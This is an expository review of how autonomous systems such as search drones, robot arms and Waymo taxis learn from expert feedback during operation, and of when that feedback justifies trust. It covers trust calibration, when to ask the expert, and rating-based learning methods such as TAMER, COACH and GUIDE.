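# Learning from expert feedback during live operation, and when it justifies trust in an autonomous system

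## What live feedback is and what would make trust justified

Some autonomous systems keep learning after release from the people who supervise them, such as air traffic controllers, drone operators and clinicians. These supervisors answer a question, rate an action, give an instruction or take over the controls, and the system behaves differently afterwards. This is useful because no designer can foresee every situation. Researchers have also hoped that people will trust a machine more, and with better reason, when it learns from experts.

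In the slides for their talk *Incorporating Human Knowledge in Autonomous Systems through Machine Learning*, Oza, Das and colleagues (2018) claimed that humans must trust the decisions of autonomous systems and that this trust "can be increased through learning from domain experts". The learning can happen offline, from data on past missions, or online, from human feedback during operations. The talk was part of ATTRACTOR, a NASA project that ran from 2017 to 2020 and used search and rescue by teams of drones as its test case.

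Most of the talk concerned the offline half. One proposed method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers from past missions what their operators were trying to achieve, assuming that most missions went about as well as they could. Other methods look for the conditions that precede a failure, or flag unusual flights for experts to label as important or harmless, as Oza, Das and Matthews did in *Ask-the-Expert*. For live use, the slides included only checks of current data for anomalies and "tie-breaker" choices, in which an expert picks between actions that the system rates as equal or nearly so. The closing slide listed "real-time/in-time versions" as future work.

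The project did not get much further with that half. Oza, Bradner and colleagues demonstrated the methods on simulated multi-drone missions in *Anomaly Detection, Active Learning, Precursor Identification, and Human Knowledge* (2021), and the pandemic indefinitely postponed ATTRACTOR's final integrated flight test. NASA's fact sheet *ATTRACTOR* (2021) still listed expert knowledge of anomalies and their precursors as a way to "facilitate trust". The claim about feedback during real operations was therefore still a proposal when the project closed, as it had been in 2018.

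### One drone and its operator

Suppose a drone is searching a wooded hillside for a missing walker while an operator watches its video. The drone has a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, which is usually a trained model. Under this policy, it stops and sends an alert when it detects a likely person. The operator is the expert, someone who knows the work and supervises the system. She sees a pale boulder in the video and dismisses the alert. Her dismissal is live feedback, information that an expert gives while the system is doing real work. If the drone's policy then changes so that it passes over similar boulders, that change is an update.

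Much supervision never updates the system being supervised. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) describes a realistic simulated search in which one operator oversees several drones. A neural network, trained beforehand, marks possible people and gives each a confidence score. If the score passes a high threshold, the drone stops and waits for the operator. If it passes only a lower one, the drone scans around the object and sends an alert that expires if she is busy. The operator has to approve each suspected target because such detectors, even ones that do well on benchmarks, mistake tree limbs and rocks for people and miss real victims. Her answer resolves the alert but doesn't change the detector. She can also change the drone's behavior by resetting the thresholds by hand, say for dense forest, but that change reflects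 what she has learned rather than any learning by the system.

Other systems use an answer once. In *Reasoning Knowledge-Gap in Drone Planning via LLM-based Active Elicitation* (Fang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a drone asked its operator yes-or-no questions, such as whether the smoke ahead was safe to fly through, but only when the answer would alter its route or target. The reply changed the drone's map and its plan for that flight. In simulation, the success rate was 77% without questions and 100% with them. The drone asked an average of 1.4 questions per mission, compared with 2.0 for a version that asked about everything uncertain. Live feedback can therefore help a lot without updating the policy, but the drone will have to ask again if there is smoke on the next flight.

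Learning from records differs from learning from live feedback in what the data contain and how much time is available. When Oza and colleagues looked for precursors of aborted landings in data from 1,000 flights, the records held positions, speeds and weather but not the pilots' switch settings or control commands, so the method had to infer the pilots' actions from changes in the aircraft's state. A live answer is tied to the situation that prompted it. But engineers working from records can clean the data, retrain the model and test it while nothing is in the air, whereas a live update may take effect in the middle of a search, based on an answer from someone with other alerts waiting.

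### Trustworthiness, trust and reliance

The 2018 claim is about increasing trust, and whether that is desirable depends on the system. In *Autonomy Teaming & TRAjectories for Complex Trusted Operational Reliability*, ATTRACTOR's leaders Alexandrov and Allen (2019) treat trustworthiness as an attribute of the system, the assurance that it does what is required and not what is prohibited, and trust as an attribute of the participants, their readiness to rely on another part of the system for a decision, advice or action. They add that trustworthiness should be a prerequisite to trust. Allen (2018) writes in *Serious Gaming for Building a Basis of Certification via Trust and Trustworthiness* that someone has to prove trustworthiness with measures suited to the context, whereas trust grows over many interactions through trustworthy behaviour and transparency.

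Allen, Alexandrov and Puig-Navarro (2021), in *ATTRACTOR*, call for "rational trust", which people grant only to trustworthy systems, though they concede that in a difficult situation a doubtful action may be the only one available. They compare such systems with pilots. Nobody understands all the mechanisms behind a pilot's judgement, yet training, tests and periodic rechecks give good grounds for a licence, and a machine would need the same continual reassessment. On this view, justified trust rests on evidence of trustworthiness and changes when that evidence changes. The second condition is especially demanding for a system that learns in service. As Allen and colleagues point out, conventional verification takes the model as fixed, so a test result is evidence about the policy that was tested, which may differ from the one now running.

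Being ready to rely on a system is different from relying on it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the standard review of the older research, classes trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, with intentions in between. ATTRACTOR's "readiness" is closer to an intention, but it is still distinct from behaviour. An operator may trust the drone but fly it by hand because she is confident in her own flying, or doubt it but let it carry on because she has no time to step in. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of what people accepted and rejected.

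People can rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who relied on a malfunctioning navigation system for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and paper-mill operators who refused automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. In current usage, as set out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), over-reliance means accepting wrong advice and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Reliance is appropriate when people can tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly.

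Lee and See distinguish three aspects of how well trust matches ability. Calibration is how well the level of trust corresponds to what the automation can do. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in ability. When resolution is poor, a large change in the machine's ability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right part of the system at the right time, so that an operator trusts the drone's navigation but not its detector, or its detector at noon but not at dusk. Their advice to designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust", a different goal from the one in the 2018 slides.

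### Four links

Live feedback produces justified trust only if the expert knows something the system doesn't, the update captures that knowledge, people can tell that it did, and they adjust how much they rely on the system accordingly. Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

In Fang's smoke example, the expert knew more than the drone, which could not have determined from any camera angle whether the smoke was toxic. But an operator who sees the same blurred picture as the detector may have nothing to add, and she may be overloaded. Barr and colleagues cite research in which operators worked well with two drones, but even experienced operators struggled with three. Under the tie-breaker proposal, if the drone's ratings are accurate, a near-tie means that either action will do about as well, so the expert's choice adds little. Her choice helps much only when the ratings are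 wrong because they leave out something she knows.

The policy can then learn the wrong rule from the update. A single dismissal, "not a person", might apply to this boulder, to pale boulders in general, or to anything seen from this height in low sun. A policy that learns the broadest rule may fly past a walker in a pale jacket. It is also hard to list in advance where a learned detector will go wrong. Allen and colleagues note that changing a few pixels, too slightly for a human eye to notice, can make such a model misclassify an image badly.

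Even if an update is good, the operator still has to find that out, and what she can observe depends on how she is working. Lee and See point out that people cannot watch automation carry out actions unless they are relying on it, so an operator who has switched to manual flying after a string of false alarms never sees that the false alarms have stopped. Displays can also mislead. In experiments they review, more realistic images increased trust in a system that pointed out targets, and people trusted websites for surface features with no obvious connection to what the system could do. A message reading "thank you, I have learned from your correction" could also increase trust, whether or not the system had learned anything.

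Finally, operators' reliance changes slowly and not always by the right amount. In the studies Lee and See review, a fault had its largest effect on trust immediately and a residual effect that faded over time, and a model of this kind accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in operators' reliance. Automation that began unreliable and improved was trusted less than its later performance justified. This is a problem for live learning, because a system that learns during operation is supposed to start poor and improve. Too much trust is also a danger, since people may monitor highly trusted automation less, and their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults.

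A rise in trust is therefore weak evidence for the chain as a whole. An operator who enjoys being consulted may trust the drone more after an update that did nothing or made it worse.

### A worked example

The following invented figures show how much the usual measures can diverge. The drone makes 100 decisions before an update and 100 after it. Each decision is either right or wrong, and the operator accepts or rejects it. Assume that rejecting a wrong decision corrects it and that rejecting a right one makes it wrong.

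| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions by the drone | 80 | 90 |
| Right decisions the operator accepts | 76 of 80 (95%) | 88 of 90 (98%) |
| Wrong decisions the operator accepts | 12 of 20 (60%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| All decisions accepted | 88 | 97 |
| Right outcomes after the operator's review | 84 | 89 |

The rise in right decisions from 80% to 90% is a gain in trustworthiness, at least on these decisions, and it would have occurred even if the operator had paid no attention. The rise in acceptance from 88% to 97% is a change in reliance and is consistent with greater trust. If she had kept accepting 95% of right decisions and 60% of wrong ones, acceptance would still have risen to 91.5% because more decisions were right. The remaining 5.5 points come from her accepting decisions more readily, and the acceptance rate cannot show whether she had good reason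 to.

The operator now accepts 9 errors instead of 12, which is an improvement for the missing walker. But at her old acceptance rate she would have accepted only 6 of the 10 remaining errors, so the update removed six accepted errors and her new habits added three. She also wrongly rejects only 2 correct decisions, where the old rate predicts 4.5. Whether this makes up for the three added errors depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and in a search, missing a person is far worse than making a wasted stop.

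Over-reliance, the share of errors the operator accepts, rises from 60% to 90% after the update. Under-reliance, the share of right decisions she rejects, falls from 5% to about 2%. She has nearly stopped distinguishing right decisions from wrong ones, as the gap between her acceptance rates for the two shrinks from 35 percentage points to about 8. In every 100 decisions before the update, her review added four right outcomes to the drone's 80. Afterwards it takes one away from the drone's 90, so she would do slightly better to accept everything.

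She may still be reviewing as carefully as before, however. Experts correct the errors they notice, so an update made from their corrections will tend to remove the noticeable ones. Suppose the update repaired the 8 errors she caught among the original 20, plus two others. She would then accept all 10 that remained, even if she was just as careful. The jump to 90% is a warning either way, because her review now catches almost nothing, but it shows a change in her trust only if the errors are as easy to spot as before. To find out whether her trust changed, one would have to show her comparable errors from both periods.

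The figures also do not include what the operator would have decided unaided, so she may have already reached some of the 88 right decisions she accepts after the update herself, without relying on the system. Partly for this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people decide first and then see the advice. An operator with a drone hovering over a suspected casualty will seldom have time to make a separate decision first.

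*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in real people, with the quality of the advice held constant. In the experiment, 240 participants judged whether used cars were reasonably priced, with advice from an AI model that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the model's overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications, with an explanation for each. The second group made more correct final decisions (66.9% against 61.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). Harder errors cannot explain the difference, since all the listings came from the same pool. The fall in overriding was not statistically clear across the four displays tested, but it was when the researchers pooled the displays with separate verdicts and compared them with those without (35.8% against 41.9%).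 Overall, people behaved almost exactly as if they had simply agreed with the model more often, and both groups did worse than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its advice. The model did not learn from its users, so the experiment bears only on how people interpret a system and act on that interpretation.

With live feedback, the same pattern would also affect what the system learns. In the worked example, the operator rejects 12 decisions before the update, 8 of them correctly. Afterwards she rejects 3, one of them correctly. If the next update learns from her rejections, it will have a quarter as many to learn from, and most of them will be wrong.

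## Deciding when to ask the expert

In the worked example, the operator reviewed all 100 of the drone's decisions. Most experts don't have time for that, so a system that learns from people needs a way to choose which cases to ask them about. Methods for choosing these cases are called active learning. The system selects a case, an expert answers, the model retrains on the answer, and the cycle repeats until the model is good enough or the expert runs out of time. During live operation, a question may also delay the work until the expert answers.

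### The ask-or-act rule

Under the basic rule, the system should ask the expert when the expected loss from acting alone is greater than the burden of asking. This means asking when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the system's own choice is wrong, *L* is the loss if it is, and *c* is the burden of asking.

Suppose a question takes 5 minutes and an error wastes 600 minutes, perhaps because a team has to search the same hillside again. At a 2% chance of error, acting alone loses 12 minutes on average, so the system should ask, but at 0.5% it loses only 3, so the system should act. The break-even point is 5 ÷ 600, or about 0.83%. The decision depends on how much time an error would waste as well as how likely it is. If an error wasted only 60 minutes, the system should act alone at any chance of error below 8.3%.

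This version assumes that the expert is always right. If the outcome still has a chance *r* of being wrong after she answers, asking removes only part of the risk, and the system should ask when (*p* − *r*) × *L* is greater than *c*. If the chance of error is 2% when the system acts alone and 1.5% after it asks, the question saves 3 minutes on average but takes 5. The simple rule also leaves out learning. At a 0.5% chance of error, a question takes more time than it saves on the current decision, but if the answer removes the same risk from even one later decision, it saves 6 minutes in all. A system that learns from answers should therefore ask more often than one that uses each answer once.

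A more serious problem is that the system has to estimate *p* itself. If the true chance of error is 2% but the system estimates 0.5%, it acts alone and loses 12 minutes on average, when a question would have taken 5. If those two figures are swapped, it asks, and spends 5 minutes to avoid an average loss of 3. A needless question wastes at most 5 minutes, but failing to ask can waste nearly 600 if the system is almost certainly wrong and estimates almost no chance of error. Such a system also never asks the question that would expose its mistake, so correcting it takes something other than the system's own questions.

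It is also hard to check *p* from outside. Engineers would need about 360 independent test cases without an error to show with 95% confidence that the error rate in one kind of situation is below 0.83%. They would need about 360 more for the next kind of situation.

### Signs that a choice may be wrong

In practice, designers rely on warning signs that are easier to measure than *p*. *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2009) combines two of them. Its software agent learns from demonstrations, each of which records a situation and the action a teacher chose in it. Before each action, the algorithm checks how confident the model is in its choice and how close the situation is to one the teacher has already demonstrated. If the confidence is too low or the situation is too unfamiliar, the agent pauses and requests a demonstration.

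Confidence is low when the teacher has chosen different actions in situations that look alike to the agent, perhaps because its sensors are noisy or because she can see something they miss. The algorithm checks for novelty separately because a model can be highly confident about situations far from anything in its data. Chernova and Veloso give the example of demonstrations that form a ring around an empty center, where many models would be most confident despite having no data. The algorithm therefore requests a demonstration whenever the distance to the nearest known situation is more than three times the average distance between neighboring demonstrations.

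Designers of earlier systems had picked a single confidence threshold by hand. Chernova and Veloso's algorithm instead calculates a separate threshold for each decision boundary in the model. It tests the model on demonstrations held back from training and sets each threshold to the average confidence of the wrong answers at that boundary. This ties confidence to actual error, but only roughly, because some of those wrong answers had confidence above the average, and the agent would make similar mistakes without asking the expert.

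One experiment compared five ways of choosing demonstrations on a simulated highway, where the agent drove at 60 mph among slower cars and could only stay in its lane or move one lane left or right. All five began with the same 300 demonstrations.

| How the agent got its demonstrations | Demonstrations by the end | Time in contact with another car |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher chose them unaided | 1,300 | 2.7% |
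| Agent asked, with one fixed threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Agent asked, with calculated thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher corrected mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| Agent asked and teacher corrected mistakes | 703 | 0% |

Letting the agent ask for help saved the teacher much work, provided that the thresholds were good. But the agent kept hitting cars after it had stopped asking, typically by merging too close and touching a bumper. It was highly confident in those choices, so neither check caught them. Only the versions in which the teacher could also correct mistakes eliminated the collisions. The simulator also made her job easier than it would be on a road. It paused for every request, and in the test of corrections alone it ran at less than half speed so that she could correct accurately. A car in a fast lane cannot simply stop to wait for an answer, though a drone can often hover.

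A situation can also be familiar and still dangerous. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) hands a decision to a person when the situation is novel or risky, and fits the requests to a budget. For the drone in the hillside search, snow cover would be novel the first time, while a narrow gap between trees would remain risky even after a hundred flights through similar gaps.

A budget matters when there are more worthwhile questions than time to answer them. An operator with an hour can answer twelve 5-minute questions. If twenty decisions each carry an expected loss of more than 5 minutes, the system should ask about the twelve with the largest expected losses. An expected loss of more than 5 minutes is then not enough to justify a question, because answering it takes time from another question that was also worth asking.

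Another trigger is a near-tie between actions. Chernova and Veloso describe "Ask For Help", a 1996 framework by Clouse in which an agent requests advice when its quality estimates for all the available actions are about equal. Like NASA's proposed tie-breaker choices, this helps little when the estimates are accurate, because the choice then makes little difference. But a near-tie in confidence can occur even when the choice matters a great deal. If a model puts 51% on turning left and 49% on turning right, both turns may be harmless, or one may be fatal. A near-tie in confidence is therefore a useful trigger only alongside some estimate of the stakes.

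### Rare events and the Denver flights

When the cases that matter are rare, a model may have too few examples to learn to recognize others. Most-likely-positive selection addresses this by asking the expert about the case the model rates most likely to be one of the rare ones. *Active Learning with Rationales for Identifying Operationally Significant Anomalies in Aviation* (Sharma, Das and colleagues, 2016) used this method in a NASA study of flights landing at Denver.

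The study covered the last 30 nautical miles of about 2,400 flights from August 2014. An anomaly detector marked 153 of them as statistically unusual, without any information about which flights were unsafe. Two experts then judged all 153 independently and settled their disagreements afterwards. They found 26 flights operationally significant, meaning that these raised a real concern such as a safety risk, and dismissed the other 127. The review took about 33 hours, or 13 minutes a flight, spread over several weeks because the experts had little time.

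The experts also gave reasons, which the researchers turned into new features, or inputs to the model. One reason was loss of separation between aircraft. The data already contained the relevant distances as separate numbers, and the new feature combined them into a yes-or-no test. It was true if the nearest aircraft was less than 3 miles away horizontally and less than 1,000 feet vertically, and was neither on a parallel runway nor in the same flow of traffic. For flights that overshot the turn onto their final approach, the feature was whether the overshoot exceeded a threshold. "Unusual flight path" was vaguer, so the researchers averaged the paths of all flights landing on each runway and measured how far a flight strayed from that average over its last ten recorded points. They gave each new feature 100 times the weight of an original one.

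Only the significant flights produced new features. When the experts dismissed a flight, they tended to say that an overshoot was small or that speed was not a factor, which is hard to turn into a test. The researchers note that explaining why something is not an anomaly is often difficult, if not impossible.

To measure the benefit, they replayed the review. The learner began with one significant flight and one insignificant one, then selected others one at a time and received the experts' label for each, up to a limit of 45 flights. The main measure was precision in the top five, the share of the classifier's five highest-ranked flights that were significant. The learner reached a precision of 0.8 after 8 labeled flights with reasons, compared with 32 without them. A learner that took flights at random, or in the anomaly detector's order, did not reach 0.7 within the limit.

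That fourfold saving applies only to the top five. To reach a precision of 0.75 in the top ten, the learner needed 29 labeled flights with reasons, compared with 34 without. The researchers chose the weight of 100 by comparing four settings on the same flights, because they had too few to set some aside. This may have inflated the result.

They then tried the classifier on other months. In July 2014, when 24 of 149 labeled flights were significant, it raised precision from the anomaly detector's 0.4 to about 0.46 in the top five and 0.5 in the top ten. In July 2015, it raised precision from 0.2 to about 0.3 in the top five and 0.42 in the top ten. The percentage gain was large that month mainly because the detector had done so badly. The classifier's top five were no better than five flights picked at random, which would have had an average precision of about 0.33 because 84 of the 257 labeled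 flights were significant.

The saving in expert time was also a projection. Sharma and colleagues estimated that the review would take less than a third as long because learning leveled off after about 35 labels, but the experts in their study had already labeled everything. Das, Avrekh and colleagues (2017) point out in *ASK-the-Expert* that simulated active learning cannot deliver its main benefit, because somebody has to review all the examples beforehand. They built a tool of the same name to solve this problem. It shows experts only the flights that the learner selects, displays each alongside others landing on the same runway, and collects a label and a reason. The software settles disagreements between experts by majority vote or passes them to an investigator, and then builds the new features automatically. When Oza and colleagues reported on the finished project in 2019, deployment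 among aviation safety analysts was still a goal.

The experts reviewed past flights in batches, so no flight depended on their answers, and they typed their reasons into a spreadsheet for the researchers to convert later. The study is good evidence that a system can learn more from a label when the expert also gives a reason, but it does not test whether an operator with a drone in the air could give a usable reason in time.

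### Robots that learn when they need help

Two systems from 2026 learn when a robot arm needs help during its training. Both use reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error. They build on HIL-SERL, a method that relies on an operator to watch the arm and take over when it gets stuck. The new systems aim to make these takeovers less frequent.

*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the total reward for the task minus a fixed penalty for every step at which a person intervenes, an objective that resembles the ask-or-act rule. The system triggers help when the arm makes too little progress. At each step, the model estimates how promising the arm's position will be if it continues with its current action. The system adds up how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate, giving older steps less weight, and multiplies the total by how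 much of the task remains. A single low estimate is not enough to trigger help, because an arm often passes through poor positions while it adjusts its grip. If the score is too high, a recovery policy steers the arm toward a good position that an earlier attempt reached from a similar failure.

Across five tasks, including inserting a tube and folding a towel, people controlled 14.6% of the training steps, compared with 34.3% under HIL-SERL alone. Average success rose from 81% to 88%. However, the trigger first activates an automated recovery policy, and a person steps in only when that policy does not solve the problem.

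The recovery system is fixed before training on the task begins, so it cannot adapt as the arm improves. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a scheduler alongside the policy. At each decision point, the scheduler picks one of three controllers: the policy itself, a controller that steers back toward a successful demonstration, or CodePolicy, a structured plan of arm and gripper movements for the task. The scheduler learns from results how valuable each controller is and is penalized slightly for using either helper. It must also leave the policy unassisted for a while at intervals, because a reliable helper could otherwise hide that the policy no longer needs it. On a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from zero to 88%.

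Over its five tasks, UniIntervene++ achieved an average success rate of 89.67%, with a person in control for 0.77% of training steps. Human and automated interventions together took up 56.04% of steps. The system has learned when to use its automated helpers, but its scheduler cannot call a person. Human takeover is an outside safety override that operators used mainly in the early stages, and someone still has to notice when it is needed. The 0.77% excludes the time spent watching for that moment and the work of preparing the demonstrations and CodePolicy. When Lin and colleagues removed CodePolicy on two of the tasks, success fell to zero.

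Studies are hard to compare even when they use the same name for a measure. A June paper and an October paper both report HIL-SERL's results on wiping a whiteboard with the same model of arm. People controlled 30.5% of the steps in the June paper and 63.11% in the October one. This share seems to depend heavily on the set-up and on how readily an operator steps in, as well as on what the robot can do.

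### Waymo's remote assistance

Waymo's driverless taxis request help from people while operating on public roads. The company classes them as Level 4, meaning that within set areas and conditions they do all the driving and nobody has to be ready to take over. Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (McNamara, 2026) is the company's fullest account of the arrangement. When a car encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a pool of remote agents, and one trained in that kind of request responds, on average within seconds. The agents do not monitor particular cars. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty at any one time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

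The requests range from checking whether a car is clean to finding a way around an obstacle. In one example from Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a car encounters traffic cones in an unusual arrangement and sends a human agent a question about which lane they close. The agent can watch live video from the car, rewind it, and see a 3D picture of what the car has detected. The agent may answer the question, tell the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path.

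The car's software keeps control and can delay or reject the advice. In one case, a car waited before following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. McNamara mentions one exception. If a car has stopped beside the shoulder of a high-speed road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February, nobody had used this tool outside training.

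Koopman points out in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that being in charge of a task is different from performing it, so a person may perform part of the driving even if, as Waymo states, the car is always in charge. A remote agent who decides whether a lane is open makes a judgment that a human driver would normally make.

McNamara writes that a Waymo car may send a request even when it could proceed with confidence, and that the car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an agent answers. Under the ask-or-act rule, this is sensible while agents are available, because an unneeded request does very little harm.

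Asking the expert can suddenly become more disruptive, however. In December 2025 a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from an agent. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, and that the spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion. The threshold for requesting confirmation had worked in smaller outages but was too cautious when so many cars reached it at once. Waymo responded with a software update that gives the cars information about regional outages so that they can proceed more decisively.

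The person who answers can also be wrong. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) preliminary findings on a case from January 12, 2026, in Austin, Texas. A Waymo car with nobody inside had correctly stopped for a school bus. It sent an agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", although the bus was flashing red lights and had its stop arms out, and the car drove past. There was no crash, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. But the car had made the right decision before it received the agent's answer, and its ability to reject bad advice did not prevent the mistake. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) cites the case as a reason to doubt the industry's assurance that its vehicles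 would ignore dangerous advice.

An asking rule also fails when a car does not detect that anything is in doubt. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November after some had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo gives a lane closure as an example of something to ask about, but a car will ask only if it detects that a lane may be closed.

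Nobody outside these companies can tell how well their thresholds work. Markey's office asked seven of them how often their vehicles need human help, and all seven refused to give a figure. Waymo treats the number as a trade secret, though McNamara writes that requests per mile have fallen materially as the software has improved. The rate could have fallen because the cars make fewer mistakes, or because Waymo raised the threshold for asking, as it did for dark signals after the power failure. To tell which, one would need to know how often the cars are wrong when they don't ask.

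## Learning from ratings, approvals and spoken instructions

Once the expert has responded, a learning method has to turn the response into an update. This is hardest with evaluative feedback, such as ratings, approvals and vetoes, which judges what the system did without showing what it should have done instead. If the drone's operator presses a "bad" button, the drone receives one number, which does not specify whether it flew too fast, too high or in the wrong direction.

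Ratings are useful because people can often judge work they could not do themselves. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, give the example of flying a simulated helicopter, which a non-expert can judge even though only an expert can demonstrate it. They add that a person may know that a system did badly without knowing why, and can then rate it more easily than advise it.

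### Two readings of "good" and "bad"

Knox and Stone's method, TAMER, treats a rating as a fixed property of an action in a given situation. A person watches the system and presses one key for good or another for bad. A model compares this rating with the one it predicted and adjusts to reduce the error. At the next step, the model predicts a rating for every available action, and the system takes the action with the highest predicted rating. If the person presses nothing, the model doesn't change, because she may be distracted or satisfied. TAMER uses only the immediate rating, assuming that the person has already taken the long-term consequences into account.

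Learning from ratings can be quick. Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris, and by the third game it cleared an average of about 66 lines. The best comparable method without a human trainer cleared about 5 lines at that stage and peaked at 50 after 120 games. Other methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they learned nothing in their first 500 games. Ratings therefore helped most at the start, which matters for a system that cannot be allowed to fail hundreds of times.

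COACH, from MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, treats a rating as a comparison with the system's current behavior. A positive rating means that the action was better than what the system usually does in that situation, so COACH makes it more likely. A negative rating makes it less likely, and zero changes nothing. The quantity that the rating is supposed to measure is the advantage:

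advantage of an action = value of that action − average value of what the current policy does

Suppose slowing down at the edge of a wood is worth 6 points to the search, while flying on at full speed is worth 0. At first the drone nearly always flies on, so when it does slow down, the operator rates this +6. Later it nearly always slows down, so doing so is no longer an improvement and she rates it 0. Suppose also that TAMER predicts +4 for flying on, because she praised full speed over open ground and the model has generalized from that. For simplicity, assume its prediction for slowing down is the average of the ratings she has given for it so far.

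| What the drone usually does | Rating for slowing down | Effect under TAMER | Effect under COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flies on | +6 | Prediction is +6, so the drone slows down | Slowing down becomes more likely |
| Slows down | 0, entered as a rating | Prediction falls to +3, below the +4 for flying on, so the drone stops slowing down | No change |
| Slows down | None | Prediction stays at +6, so the drone still slows down | No change |

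The operator is satisfied in both of the last two rows, but under TAMER the drone loses the behavior in one of them. The outcome depends on whether her controls distinguish a rating of zero from no rating. Weak praise can also make the drone lose the behavior under TAMER. A later rating of +1 would lower TAMER's prediction to +3.5, again below +4, while COACH would make slowing down slightly more likely.

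MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure on a small wheeled robot. They used many rapid rewards to train it under TAMER to stay still when it saw a ball, and then trained it to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were present, it correctly stayed still. After they rewarded this once, more weakly than in the earlier bursts, it moved forward.

COACH has the opposite weakness. If the operator rates by a fixed standard and gives +1 for flying on because it is acceptable, COACH makes flying on more likely, even though she would prefer the drone to slow down. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) analyzes COACH with feedback based on the immediate payoff, on whether the action matches the desired policy, and on the advantage. It finds that COACH can perform suboptimally with all three,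 including advantage feedback, which it was designed for, and proves that a modified version converges for each.

To find out how people rate a learner's behavior, MacGlashan and colleagues asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. For two rounds, the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the participant's group. In the third round, every dog took the same acceptable but indirect route. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the first step of this route +9.8 on average if their dog had previously behaved badly, −18.3 if it had behaved acceptably and −10.8 if it had behaved well.

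The same step therefore earned praise or punishment depending on what came before, which contradicts TAMER's interpretation of feedback. The results also only partly fit COACH's interpretation. A dog that repeats its usual acceptable route does no better or worse than before, so a pure comparison would give it about zero, but participants punished it, perhaps because they expected progress by then. People seem to combine comparison with a standard of their own, and a learning method can't separate the two from the number alone.

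### Matching a late reaction to an action

Ratings also arrive late, usually by 0.2 to 0.8 seconds according to MacGlashan and colleagues, and a fast system may act several times in that interval. If a drone flying at 10 meters per second applies a rating to an action it took one second after the one the operator was rating, it learns about a place 10 meters from the one the operator meant.

TAMER divides each rating among recent actions according to how likely it is that the person was rating each one. In one of Knox and Stone's tests, a simulated car acted about every 150 milliseconds, and they assumed that a rating was equally likely to come at any delay between 200 and 600 milliseconds. If a rating arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit because nobody could have reacted to it yet. The action before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. Most of the credit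 therefore goes to actions the person may not have been judging, and the method relies on many ratings to average out the error.

COACH instead shifts each rating back by a fixed delay and then lets its effect fade over earlier actions. On the wheeled robot, which acted every 33 milliseconds, the shift was six actions, or about 0.2 seconds. For ordinary ratings of +1 and −1, the effect halved with about every 0.45 seconds further back in time. For a special rating of +4, it halved only after going back nearly four minutes, so the trainer could reward a whole sequence at once. One of the researchers used COACH to teach the robot five behaviors in under two minutes each, but a trainer who knows the algorithm this well is a favorable case.

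### Continuous ratings and a stand-in for the rater

The largest of these studies tested people with no such knowledge. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), a project of Duke University and the Army Research Laboratory, recruited 50 adults to train software agents in three simulated games. Participants gave a continuous rating by moving a mouse pointer over a scale, and the system recorded the rating at every step. This lets a rater express degrees of approval without stopping to choose which key to press, but an inattentive rater also keeps sending ratings.

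GUIDE treats feedback in a third way, as a reward to accumulate. It adds each rating to the game's own reward, such as points for finding a treasure, and trains the agent to maximize the total over time. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that this approach can lead a system to repeat a sequence of actions that earns praise without finishing the task, though the game's own reward should counteract this if it is strong enough.

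While the person rates, a second neural network learns to predict her ratings. After ten minutes she stops, and this network supplies the ratings for another ten minutes of training. In the two harder games, finding treasure in a maze and chasing an opponent, agents trained with GUIDE had success rates up to 30% higher than agents that learned from the game's reward alone. They also reached the other agents' level in half the time. In a simple bowling game, the ratings made little difference.

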